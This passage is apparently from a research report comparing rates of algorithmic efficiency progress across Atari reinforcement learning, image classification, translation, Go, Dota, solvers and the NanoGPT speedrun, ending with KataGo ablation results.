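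Progress in pixel-based control continued for at least another year. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that EfficientZero, an agent based on MuZero, scored 942 out of 1,000 on a ball-catching task after 100,000 steps. The previous best agent had scored 769. This comparison holds the amount of experience constant instead of the score, so it doesn't give a doubling time.

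### The growth in training frames

Atari scores rose partly because researchers trained their agents for much longer. DQN's 200 million frames per game equal 39 days of continuous play. By 2020 the largest projects used 90 billion frames, or almost 48 years of play. This 450-fold increase is equivalent to doubling about every 7 months. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objects that no human record holder can have practised that long, because the games aren't that old, and urges researchers to stay within 200 million frames.

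Dorner tracked the best median score to see how much the extra frames mattered. With no limit on frames, the score doubled about every 12 months. Among agents that used 200 million frames, it doubled every 23 months. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress in scores came from more frames, and the other half from a combination of better algorithms and more compute.

The split is only approximate, since each trend depends on a handful of agents, and twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability. Still, record Atari scores clearly overstate algorithmic progress. The 11-month doubling time avoids this problem because it is based on the number of frames needed to reach a fixed score. But neither it nor a limit of 200 million frames controls for compute, since researchers can train a larger network on the same frames or reuse each frame more often.

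### Frame savings since 2020

Several later papers report how many fewer frames a new agent needed than an old one, and each ratio implies a doubling time. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a modified version of Rainbow. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduced BBF in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). MEME is the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, which appeared 30 months after *Agent57* (2020).

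| Agents compared | Threshold | Reduction in frames | Months between papers | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow and modified Rainbow | close to Rainbow's median | 20 times | 49 | 11 |
| DQN and EfficientZero | close to DQN's scores, 26 games | 500 times | 81 | 9 |
| Agent57 and MEME | human level on all 57 games | 200 times | 30 | 3.9 |
| DQN and BBF | close to DQN's score, 55 games | 500 times | 99 | 11 |

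Three of the four doubling times are close to Dorner's 11 months, which suggests that the trend in frames needed continued until about 2023. However, the scores being compared match only loosely. EfficientZero beat DQN's median score (109% versus 96%) but not its mean (194% versus 220%). The comparison between BBF and DQN is better because BBF also roughly matched DQN on 29 games outside the usual 26-game benchmark. At a higher threshold, BBF needed 1 million steps to reach a score that took Rainbow 20 million. This implies a doubling time of 15 or 16 months, similar to Dorner's figures for the higher thresholds.

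MEME's 3.9 months is much shorter, but it depends heavily on the slowest game. The number of frames needed fell only 9-fold on Road Runner, which implies a doubling time of 9.5 months, and 721-fold on Skiing, which implies 3.2 months. The median reduction was 35-fold, which implies 5.8 months. Agent57 was also an inefficient starting point. It was the first agent to beat the human reference on every game, but doing so required far more data.

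MEME's median score was 1,185% after a billion frames, while Agent57 had reached 1,933% after 90 billion, so a threshold set at Agent57's score would have given no ratio. MEME also replayed each sample more often than Agent57, so some of the reduction in frames came from extra computation.

### How BBF replaced frames with computation

Agents such as DQN store past experience and learn from it in small batches, so they can use the same experience many times. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates per step in the game, and a step lasts four frames. Multiplying the replay ratio by the number of examples in each update gives the average number of times an agent uses each step.

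| | DQN | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 200 million | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Steps per game | 50 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Replay ratio | 0.25 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Examples per update | 32 | 256 | 32 |
| Average uses of each step | 8 | 307 | 256 |
| Examples processed in total | 400 million | 31 million | 26 million |

BBF used 500 times fewer game frames than DQN, but it processed only 16 times fewer examples, and each example took more computation. DQN's network has three convolutional layers, which process images. BBF's has 15 layers, each four times as wide as in the standard version of that network. This widening multiplies the arithmetic by about 16, because each layer has four times as many outputs and each output depends on four times as many inputs.

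On this rough count, BBF's training compute was about the same as DQN's. The true ratio could be several times higher or lower, since the count leaves out the difference in network depth and the extra computation BBF does to predict how its internal representation of the game will change. Even so, a 500-fold gain in sample efficiency can come with little or no gain in compute efficiency.

The same algorithm can trade computation for frames at different rates. With a replay ratio of 2 instead of 8, BBF matched DQN's final score in just under 200,000 steps. It used almost twice as many frames as in the table but processed only half as many examples. BBF's sample efficiency therefore depends on how much computation its user is willing to use.

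EfficientZero adds computation in another way, by running a new search of 50 simulated continuations for nearly all the experience it replays to compute which actions it should have taken. Ye and colleagues report that training takes seven hours per game on four graphics processors (GPUs).

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work has focused on saving time instead of frames. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six improvements to Rainbow and trained the resulting agent, BTR, on a desktop PC. BTR processed 200 million frames in under 12 hours, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow, and its interquartile mean score was 740%, compared with Rainbow's 190%. It used each step about four times on average, half as often as Rainbow, so its higher score didn't come from reusing more data. But part of the time saving came from running 64 copies of the game at once and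 learning in larger batches, which makes better use of the hardware without necessarily reducing the number of operations.

On the benchmark with only 400,000 frames, the newest gains are small and require much more compute. The agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) averages the estimates of five BBF networks. It scored 96%, compared with 84% for a single BBF network, but used about eight times as much GPU time. Making a single network five times as wide took 14 times as much GPU time and lowered the score to 72%.

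Both the new agent and its baseline used a replay ratio of 2 to save computation. BBF had already scored 104.5% in 2023 with a replay ratio of 8, which takes roughly four times as much computation as a ratio of 2. Adding updates therefore seems to improve BBF with less computation than adding networks. The new method might also do better at a higher replay ratio, but nobody has shown that.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, still listed BBF as the best agent on this benchmark. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that its new agent, also called NASDAQ, scored lower than BBF on eight of the first nine games alphabetically. On Breakout, for instance, NASDAQ scored 17 points and BBF scored 371. These results give no sign that scores are still improving as fast as they did from 2021 to 2023, but they don't prove that progress has stopped, because the papers used different test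 settings and a 2024 successor to EfficientZero also has strong results.

Newer papers also rarely report how many frames an agent needs to match an old score. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) and *From Observations to Events* (2026) both compare agents after 400,000 frames, the benchmark's convention. Someone could still update Dorner's study by reading the frame counts off learning curves, which *From Observations to Events* and *NASDAQ* include.

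### A doubling time in training compute

Neither Dorner nor any of the later Atari papers described above gives a doubling time in training compute, but two pairs of agents allow a rough estimate.

The first pair is DQN and Rainbow. Hessel and colleagues trained DQN and several of its successors on single GPUs. A run of 200 million frames took about 10 days, varying by less than 20% between agents, so computation was roughly proportional to the number of frames. Rainbow matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames, a 29-fold saving in 32 months, which means efficiency doubled every 6.6 months. Dorner's doubling time of 11 months is longer partly because it includes the period after 2018 when the record did not improve. Dorner's figure may also be a fair approximation for compute up to 2018, since successors of DQN with networks of the same size make up most of the Atari data behind it.

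The other pair is EfficientZero and BBF, which scored similarly after the same number of frames. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that BBF needed at most a quarter of EfficientZero's GPU time. The papers are 18 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 9 months or less. But GPU time is an imperfect measure of computation because it also depends on how well the software uses the chip.

Both estimates compare a successful new agent with one older agent, so they probably overstate the average pace. Even on the cautious assumption that nobody has improved on Rainbow's 29-fold saving since 2017, the compute needed to match DQN would have halved every 29 months on average between 2015 and the end of 2026. The true halving time appears to be shorter, because BTR trains faster than Rainbow and scores much higher. The average halving time since 2015 is therefore probably between 7 and 29 months,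 which includes both the 9-month and the 16-month estimates for image classification.

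## The published rates side by side

Published doubling times range from 25 days for Dota 2 to 16 months for image classification. The table lists them with the conditions behind each. The rows for retrained image classifiers, translation, Go and Dota come from Hernandez and Brown, the language-model row from Ho and colleagues, the Atari and robot-control rows from Dorner, the Stockfish row from Erdil and colleagues, and the statistical fit for images from Erdil and Besiroglu. Where a study fitted a trend instead of comparing two systems, the table gives the gain per year.

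| Domain | Resource | Threshold | Period | Research groups | Gain | Doubling time (months) | Interval or range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, retrained classifiers | training compute | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | many | 44 times | 16 | none given |
| Images, statistical fit | training compute | no single one | 2012–2022 | many | 2.5 times a year | 9 | 4 to 25 |
| Language models | training compute | no single one | 2012–2023 | many | 2.7 times a year | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
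| Translation | training compute | Seq2Seq's score | 2014–2017 | one company | 61 times | 6 | none given |
| Translation | training compute | GNMT's score | 2016–2017 | one company | 9 times | 4 | none given |
| Atari | frames | DQN's median score | 2015–2019 | one company | 2.2 times a year | 11 | 8 to 12 |
| Robot control from positions | environment steps | two scores per task | 2015–2020 | several | 2.1 times a year | 11 | 5 to 24 |
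| Robot control from images | environment steps | three scores per task | 2018–2020 | several | 5.3 times a year | 5 | 4 to 9 |
| Stockfish | search compute | no single one | 2013–2024 | one open-source project | 1.7 times a year | 15 | 11 to 19 |
| Go | training compute | AlphaGo Zero's level | about a year | one company | 8 times | 4 | none given |
| Dota 2 | training compute | OpenAI Five's level | 2 months | one company | 5 times | 0.8 | none given |

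Only the image fit and the language-model study have statistical intervals. The other ranges show how much the estimate changes with the fitting method (Atari), the task and score (robot control) or the method of converting Elo into compute (Stockfish). They leave out other errors, such as noise in the training curves, so the narrow range for Atari doesn't mean its rate is the most precisely known.

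### The same years

The ImageNet record starts in 2012 and the Atari record in February 2015. To cover roughly the same years, we can start the ImageNet comparison with GoogLeNet, from September 2014, and end it with EfficientNet, from May 2019. GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet and EfficientNet 44 times, so over those 56 months

$$T = \frac{56}{\log_2(44/4.3)} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

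For Atari, the doubling time in frames was 11 months between 2015 and 2019, so comparing the same years leaves the gap about the same size. GoogLeNet still held the record when DQN appeared, so the ImageNet period could also start in February 2015, which would give a doubling time of 15 months.

The fits for images and language assume a constant rate, so they can't show how fast methods improved in those years. Stockfish's average includes the jump in 2020 from its neural evaluation, just after the Atari period. Without that jump, its doubling time would be about 17 months instead of 15.

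### The same resource

Atari and ImageNet can be compared in training compute or in samples, and the two comparisons come out very differently.

The best evidence on compute for Atari is that Rainbow matched DQN with 29 times fewer frames and about the same computation per frame. Even if nobody improved on Rainbow before the end of 2019, the compute needed for DQN's score halved about every 12 months from February 2015, compared with every 17 months for images. Over those nearly five years, Atari agents became about 29 times as efficient, while image classifiers became 10 times as efficient. That threefold difference is small for this literature, since retuning a classifier or an Atari agent can change its measured efficiency by as much.

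The gap is much wider when measured in samples. GoogLeNet needed eight passes through the ImageNet photographs to match AlexNet, and EfficientNet needed four. Sample efficiency therefore doubled once in 56 months, compared with a doubling time of 11 months for Atari. Hernandez and Brown counted whole passes, so rounding alone could put the ImageNet figure anywhere between about 40 and 70 months, but even 40 months is much longer than Atari's 11. Designers of image classifiers had little reason to reduce the number of passes, since another pass over stored photographs takes only computation. But Atari researchers often report results at a fixed number of frames, and some tune their agents to need fewer.

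Stockfish's figure measures the computation used for playing, not training, so the closest equivalent for images is the computation a trained network uses to classify one photograph. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less of this computation after five years, a doubling time of 15 months. EfficientNet matched ResNet-50's accuracy with 10 times less after three and a half years, a doubling time of 13 months. Each doubling time comes from a single pair of networks, but both are close to Stockfish's 15 months.

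### Many groups over years, or one group over months

The Go and Dota figures each compare successive systems from one laboratory over a year or less. The translation rows show that supervised learning can look just as fast under those conditions. Google researchers built all three translation systems, which learned from pairs of English and French sentences. The transformer matched GNMT, from the year before, with a ninth of the compute, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth. Both gains imply that efficiency doubled about every four months, so the short comparison period explains the fast Go rate better than reinforcement learning does.

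Hernandez and Brown calculated that, to keep up with ImageNet over a longer period, Go would need a further threefold gain over five years and Dota a fivefold gain. Those gains are modest, but neither short comparison is evidence that they happened.

The Atari row covers several years, but it doesn't really show the progress of a whole research community either, because DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote the papers behind all 13 agents in Dorner's efficiency data. That could have made progress faster, because colleagues can combine each other's ideas quickly, or slower, because fewer people were trying. Several universities and companies contributed to the record for robot control from positions, and its average doubling time is also 11 months, which suggests that DeepMind's dominance in Atari made little difference.

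Removing the short comparisons narrows the gap more than either of the other adjustments. Dota's rate is almost twenty times ImageNet's, while Atari's is about one and a half times ImageNet's.

### Solvers as an outside check

Software for solving mathematical problems has a longer history than deep learning, and testers can run old and new versions on the same computer. Three kinds of problem have useful records:

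- **Linear programming** finds the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as limits on materials and labour.
- **Mixed-integer programming** is the same task when some quantities must be whole numbers, which makes it much harder.
- **Boolean satisfiability (SAT)** asks whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Hernandez and Brown extended a record of mixed-integer solvers that covers 21 years and 1,892 problems. Speed doubled every 13 months, for a total gain of nearly 700,000-fold. They point out that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells such a solver, designed the benchmark, did the analysis, and had an incentive to show large gains. But the tests stopped at 30,000 seconds per problem, which made the older solvers look faster than they were.

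A later study, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), found much slower progress. It estimated that over 20 years algorithms became about 50 times faster for mixed-integer problems and 9 times faster for linear ones, which gives doubling times of about 3.5 and 6.3 years. The doubling times from the two studies of mixed-integer programming therefore differ by a factor of more than three, which is larger than the gap between Atari and ImageNet. The studies cover different years and problems, and Koch and colleagues believe their averages considerably understate progress. Ho and colleagues note that 62% of the problems in one recent benchmark went from taking over 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. Problems that the old software never finished are hard to include in an average speedup, just as an efficiency factor leaves out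 the progress that first produced AlexNet.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) found that modern SAT solvers on 20-year-old computers did about as well as 20-year-old solvers on new computers. Erdil and colleagues roughly inferred a doubling time of two years from this result by assuming that hardware doubled in speed every two years.

The solver rates range from 13 months to more than six years. The long-run rates for Atari, images and language are at the fast end of that range or faster.

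### Which fields get measured

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an earlier survey with longer records for games, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades and that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year over three decades. Hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the progress in each game, although the chess estimates were very noisy.

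If better software added 25 Elo a year in chess, and a doubling of compute is worth 70 to 99 Elo, software efficiency doubled every three to four years. If hardware contributed equally and doubled every two years, software also doubled every two years. Both doubling times are longer than Stockfish's 15 months. Progress in Go before AlphaGo was also uneven. In one long-running prize contest, the handicap a program needed to beat strong young players fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point it didn't change for three years.

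Across the fields in the survey, algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats that estimate "with low confidence". Grace warns that readers should often treat such figures as optimistic rather than representative, because people notice and report on problems where progress is fast. She puts more trust in competitions planned in advance than in examples chosen afterwards.

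In her SAT data, the time needed to solve industrial and handcrafted problems in a regular competition fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009, a rate at which speed doubles every five years. Over the next two years it fell by 36% a year, which doubles speed every 19 months. By contrast, a researcher who wanted to illustrate fast progress listed a problem that took 311 seconds with a 1994 solver and 0.02 seconds with one from 1996, though possibly on different hardware.

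Linear programming has a similarly impressive example. Slides from Gurobi Optimization (2017) describe a production-planning problem that took one solver 1.5 hours in 1997 and a later version 59 seconds in 2003. That is a doubling time of 11 months. According to the same slides, linear programming algorithms have made little progress since 2004.

The broadest check on selection is Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, which covers 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. Just under half had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median depends on the size of the problem:

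| Items in the problem | Median gain per year | Doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

These figures count the steps that an exact algorithm needs in the worst case, so they aren't directly comparable with the compute needed to train a network. But they show how misleading a few examples can be. Sherry and Thompson criticise a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers for saying that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from processors "in many areas", based on data that covered only linear solvers.

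The same bias affects the published rates for both reinforcement and supervised learning. Dorner chose popular tasks and suspects that popular tasks tend to show sustained progress. Hernandez and Brown's tasks had all received heavy investment and shown large gains. Less successful areas have no rate to compare. When Dorner looked for benchmarks on physical robots, the most cited had 31 citations, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. If researchers mostly measure fast-moving fields, the published rates will look more alike than the fields really are.

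Similar rates may also have a common cause. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that faster computers let researchers try more ideas and find better ones. Fields that use similar hardware could then progress at similar rates without sharing any techniques.

### Whether the rates can be ranked

The intervals for training compute overlap too much to show whether reinforcement learning or supervised learning has progressed faster. A doubling time of 12 months falls within every long-run range in the first table except the one for robot control from images, which covers only two years. Which field appears faster also depends on the image study we use, because the rough Atari figure of 12 months is shorter than the 17 months from retrained classifiers but longer than the 9 months from the statistical fit.

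The data don't show that the rates are equal, because they can't rule out a twofold difference in doubling time in either direction. Over five years, doubling every 8 months gives a 180-fold gain, while doubling every 16 months gives a 13-fold gain.

The difference in samples is more likely to be real. Atari agents came to need far less experience, while image classifiers saved only a few passes over their data, and the gap is too wide for rounding to explain. Erdil and Besiroglu's fit also supports this, since it shows no clear gain in the use of distinct images. But part of the difference reflects what researchers were trying to save, so it isn't clear that samples are inherently easier to save in reinforcement learning.

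## Why newly studied problems show fast early gains

The four fastest rates of improvement in training compute, two from games and two from translation, all start from a system that had only just reached its level of performance. The first system to succeed usually uses much more compute than it needs, so the next can use much less. Only a few records cover enough time to show whether progress then slows down.

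### Go, Dota and translation

Hernandez and Brown didn't retrain the game and translation systems. They took estimates of total training compute and asked how far into its run the newer system was when it matched the older one. The smaller version of the transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in all, and it reached the score of Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, about 20% of the way through. Seq2Seq had used 4.0 × 10¹⁹, so the efficiency factor is

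$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61$$

The table breaks down this factor and two others. Dividing the second column by the third gives the fourth.

| Older and newer system | Compute of the older full run relative to the newer one | Share of the newer run needed | Efficiency factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq and the smaller transformer | 12 | 20% | 61 | 6 |
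| GNMT and the larger transformer | 6.1 | 68% | 9 | 4 |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 4.4 | 56% | 8 | 4 |

The time span for Go is doubtful. Hernandez and Brown put AlphaZero about a year after AlphaGo Zero, probably because they cite its 2018 journal article. But DeepMind released the first AlphaZero paper in December 2017, about seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper. With those dates, the same eightfold gain means a doubling every 16 days. The choice of publication date changes the estimated rate by a factor of more than seven, so the estimate isn't very reliable.

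For Dota, OpenAI trained a second copy of OpenAI Five from scratch, called Rerun, which reached the original's skill with a fifth of the compute, two months after the original's match against the professional team OG. The original had trained for ten months, while the game's rules changed about every two weeks. OpenAI had also modified the system during training while preserving what the system had learned, a procedure called surgery. Rerun trained only on the final version of the game and needed no surgery. Hernandez and Brown say that the changing game accounted for some of the original's extra compute, but they can't say how much. If it accounted for half of the fivefold gain, efficiency would have doubled in six weeks instead of 25 days.

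Two months also seems too short a period for Dota. The original run began with methods from ten months earlier, and OpenAI developed many of the later methods during that run. Counted from the start of the run, the fivefold gain took about a year, or a doubling every five months.

Supervised learning can also show fast early gains. Translation, a supervised task, matches Go's four-month doubling time, and its doubling time is still only six months when measured over three years. Both translation figures make progress look faster because they end with the transformer, one of the largest single advances in the field. A year earlier, the newest system was GNMT, which used 3.5 times as much compute as Seq2Seq to get a better score.

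### Why the second system is cheaper

A team that wants to beat champions or set a translation record has little reason to look for the least compute that would do it, because training a large network for a long time is safer. Afterward, the same team or other researchers can find out how much of that compute was necessary. The first team also spends compute on detours, as OpenAI did when it kept adapting one Dota system for ten months.

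First systems often miss improvements that other researchers already know about. The best-documented example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) reports that the contest started from Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text. Entrants try to reach that loss sooner on the same hardware. Nine days after the baseline, a better learning rate and a newer way of encoding word positions had cut the time to 31.4 minutes.

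METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI coding assistant to help classify the contest's first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and new inventions only 1.6. The first 20 records included only one invention, an optimizer called Muon. One of the larger early savings, 30% of the training time, came mainly from switching to a newly released library. Most of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research.

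The choice of threshold also makes early gains look larger. Researchers tend to pick a level that some system has just reached. Since most learning curves flatten towards the end, that system probably spent much of its training on small final improvements. The comparison counts its whole run, but counts the newer system's run only up to the point where it caught up. AlexNet's last 28 epochs inflated the ImageNet factor in the same way. If AlphaGo Zero was already close to its final strength halfway through its run, a fairer factor for Go would be about 4, with a doubling time of six months. The 200-fold reduction in Atari frames was also measured from the first agent to reach human level on every game.

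### A fast start followed by nothing

Suppose that Go became eight times as efficient in the first year and then made no progress for four years. Eight is three doublings, so over the whole period

$$T = \frac{60 \text{ months}}{\log_2 8} = 20 \text{ months}$$

Each year without progress on Go adds four months to its average doubling time. After three such years, it would be 16 months, the same as for ImageNet. The published rates for Go and ImageNet are therefore compatible with progress on Go having stopped.

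The mistake is much bigger in the other direction. Someone who saw only the first year and projected a four-month doubling time over five years would expect 15 doublings, or about a 33,000-fold gain, whereas the actual gain in this example is 8-fold.

### The NanoGPT record through 2026

The NanoGPT contest has kept the same target and graphics processors since May 2024, so its record can show whether early gains fade. The table combines Jordan's dated list with two later accounts. The second row starts at a slightly slower time than the first row's final time because the organisers changed the timing rules in February 2025.

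| Period | Record time | Gain | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 176 seconds | 15 times | 2.0 |
| February 2025 to May 2026 | 179.8 to 81.2 seconds | 2.2 times | 14 |
| May to October 2026 | 81.2 to 6.7 seconds | 12 times | 1.4 |
| Whole record | 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds | 400 times | 3.4 |

Progress slowed sharply after the first eight months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when most of the obvious techniques were already in use. By autumn, the record had fallen by a fifth. A commenter on the post said they had thought the contest was saturated.

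By the following spring, saving each second took a lot of work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student project that tried a couple of dozen changes to the optimizer, the network and the training schedule. Most made things worse, and the one that succeeded saved 0.6 seconds. The students called the existing code "a tight local optimum", but only in the directions people had already explored. An addition only had to help, whereas a replacement had to beat a part that experts had tuned for months. This account is useful because the official list contains only successes and so doesn't show how much effort went into the slow period.

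Five months later the record was 12 times faster. One entry combined several changes, including a shallower network and lower-precision arithmetic, and cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then reduced it to 6.7 seconds with an addition of the kind the students had recommended. While the GPUs train the model, the CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

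The last jump saved time but not data. The hint table covers 37 billion tokens, whereas the January 2025 record trained on 0.73 billion. The table also lets the model reach the target partly by looking text up. On some famous passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, although Brunborg attributes most of the improvement to ordinary phrases. Even without the hints, the time fell from 81.2 to 39.9 seconds in at most five months, much faster than the year before.

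In May 2026, the contest looked like a clear case of early gains running out. By the end of October, the slow year looked more like a pause between two bursts of progress. Atari had a similar lull in 2016. A slow stretch after a fast start shows that the known ideas are running out, but new ones can still arrive, and past results can't be used to predict when.

The first burst also complicates the contrast in sample efficiency between Atari and ImageNet. Karpathy's replication needed 10 billion tokens, and by early 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion, nearly 14 times fewer. Sample efficiency in this supervised task therefore doubled about every two months. ImageNet classifiers also made their largest savings at the start. The number of passes they needed over the data fell from 90 to 8 in a little over two years, then took almost five years to halve again. Supervised learning can evidently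 save samples quickly when the baseline is wasteful and people have a reason to try, as they do in this contest, where each extra token adds training time.

Some of these savings are probably specific to the contest, and Jordan concedes that a few of the techniques are unlikely to work at larger scale. But when contributors applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the contest's model, the larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning at a cost of $233, compared with Karpathy's $576. This 2.5-fold gain is smaller than the three- to fourfold gain the same version had achieved on the small model, though the first is measured in dollars and the second in minutes.

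### Where the other records end

ImageNet shows only mild slowing. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 13 months from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, and every 17 months from GoogLeNet to EfficientNet. The early rate depends on a single pair of networks, so the difference may not be meaningful, but it is much smaller than the sevenfold slowdown in the NanoGPT contest. Hernandez and Brown suggest that efficiency doubling only every five years would clearly show that progress had slowed, and neither record is close to that slow.

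Early progress on DawnBench was much faster. The cost of training an image classifier fell 184-fold within a year, halving about every seven weeks. Over about four years, the number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold, so most of the saving in dollars must have come from cheaper or better-used hardware. That kind of saving can't continue indefinitely, because a chip can't be more than fully used. Hernandez and Brown give no later price, so their figures don't show whether costs kept falling.

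By Karpathy's figures, which Willison reproduced, the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year over a much longer period. At that rate, the savings from DawnBench's first year would have taken almost six years. This suggests that DawnBench's pace was exceptional, but the GPT-2 average uses only the first and last prices, so it may hide fast and slow years. Many of the latest GPT-2 savings came from the NanoGPT contest.

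Hernandez and Brown's comparisons for Go, Dota and translation stop too early to show any slowing. The translation figures end in 2017 and the Dota figure ends with Rerun. There is some evidence of further progress in Go. The developer of KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, reported using about 50 times less training compute than comparable programs. If even a tenth of that saving, or about fivefold, applied at AlphaGo Zero's level, it would exceed the threefold gain that Go needed to keep up with ImageNet over the following five years. Neither comparison covers later work on Go.

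### Gains before the first success

All these calculations start from a system's first success, so they miss what Hernandez and Brown believe are the largest gains, which come before that point. If, as in their example, a scaled-up DQN would have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, efficiency doubled about ten times between the two. The first DQN paper is from 2013 and AlphaGo's is from early 2016, so each doubling would have taken about two and a half months, less than in the year after AlphaGo Zero. On this view, the quick savings after a breakthrough continue an even faster decline in the compute required.

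An earlier baseline makes the measured gain larger but less informative. The crudest way to play Go is to examine every possible continuation, which no computer could ever do. The gain over that method is enormous, but it is a poor measure of the pace of research in any particular year. In such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of quoting a single factor.

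The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and DQN is a poor starting point for Go because it had no look-ahead search. AlphaGo used a form of tree search that Go programmers had been developing for about a decade, so some of the ten doublings happened before 2013, and the estimated doubling time of two and a half months is too short. Earlier Go programs would be a fairer baseline, but they might have levelled off below AlphaGo's strength however much compute they had.

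Measurements of progress in image classification and translation also leave out the period before the first successes, AlexNet and Seq2Seq. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a new capability may represent an efficiency gain of 100 times or more. If AlexNet was a 100-fold gain, that is 6.6 doublings, more than the 5.5 that image classifiers achieved in the next seven years. Nobody has measured this gain well enough in either games or images to say which improved more before its first success.

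## Separating game-specific techniques from general methods

A technique is general to the extent that it gives a similar compute multiplier on tasks its designers did not have in mind. If it saves a factor of $M_{\text{home}}$ on the task they worked on and $M_{\text{new}}$ on another, the share of the gain that carries over, counted in doublings, is

$$g = \frac{\log M_{\text{new}}}{\log M_{\text{home}}}$$

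If a technique makes training four times as efficient in Go and twice as efficient in chess, *g* is one half. It is zero if the technique does nothing in chess and negative if it makes chess training slower. The value of *g* depends on the second task, since a technique that helps in both Go and chess can still be useless for photographs. A technique's popularity is weaker evidence of generality than an efficiency multiplier, because researchers also copy techniques that are convenient or harmless.

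### Removing one component at a time

Most systems combine many techniques, so researchers estimate the effect of each with an ablation. They retrain the system without one component and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance.

The factors from several ablations may not multiply to the total gain. Suppose two techniques solve the same problem, so that either one alone doubles efficiency and both together raise it by a factor of 2.2. Removing one lowers efficiency by a factor of only 1.1, because the other still doubles it. The product of the two factors is then 1.21, far below the real gain. Now suppose that neither technique helps without the other, but together they double efficiency. Removing either one lowers efficiency by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, twice the real gain.

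### The 50-fold saving in KataGo

The Go program KataGo has unusually detailed ablations. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, had used about 74 GPU-years on the same type of GPU. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal search. Wu also estimated self-play computation from the size of the networks and the number of positions they evaluated, and again found that KataGo used about 50 times less.

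Wu describes four of KataGo's main techniques as general. One is to vary the search effort between moves. Each game has only one result, so learning to predict the winner takes many games, which favours quick searches. Learning to choose good moves takes deeper searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's own first choice. KataGo therefore searches deeply on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and trains only on the positions it searched deeply.

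Pruning the policy target lets KataGo explore moves that look poor without training its network to favor the ones that turn out to be bad. During self-play, KataGo forces its search to spend some effort on these moves in case one is good. In AlphaZero, effort spent on exploration becomes part of the move probabilities that the network learns to copy. KataGo subtracts the forced effort first, unless the search found the move to be good.

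Each layer of a convolutional network combines information only from neighbouring points. KataGo addresses this weakness with global pooling, which computes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. The network is also trained to predict the opponent's reply. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but the extra target provides more training signal from each position.

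Other techniques depend on the rules of Go. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and what the score will be. After a loss, the network learns from these targets which part of the board it misjudged. KataGo also receives hand-made inputs, such as the number of liberties (empty points next to a group of stones) and whether a ladder, a forced chase that ends in capture, will work. Wu tested these inputs together with two small shortcuts for finishing games.

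Each ablation ran for about two days. The table gives the Elo lost at equal compute and the extra compute needed to make up for it.

| Component removed | Wu's classification | Elo lost | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying search effort | general | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration and pruning | general | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | general | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | general | 74 | 1.30 |
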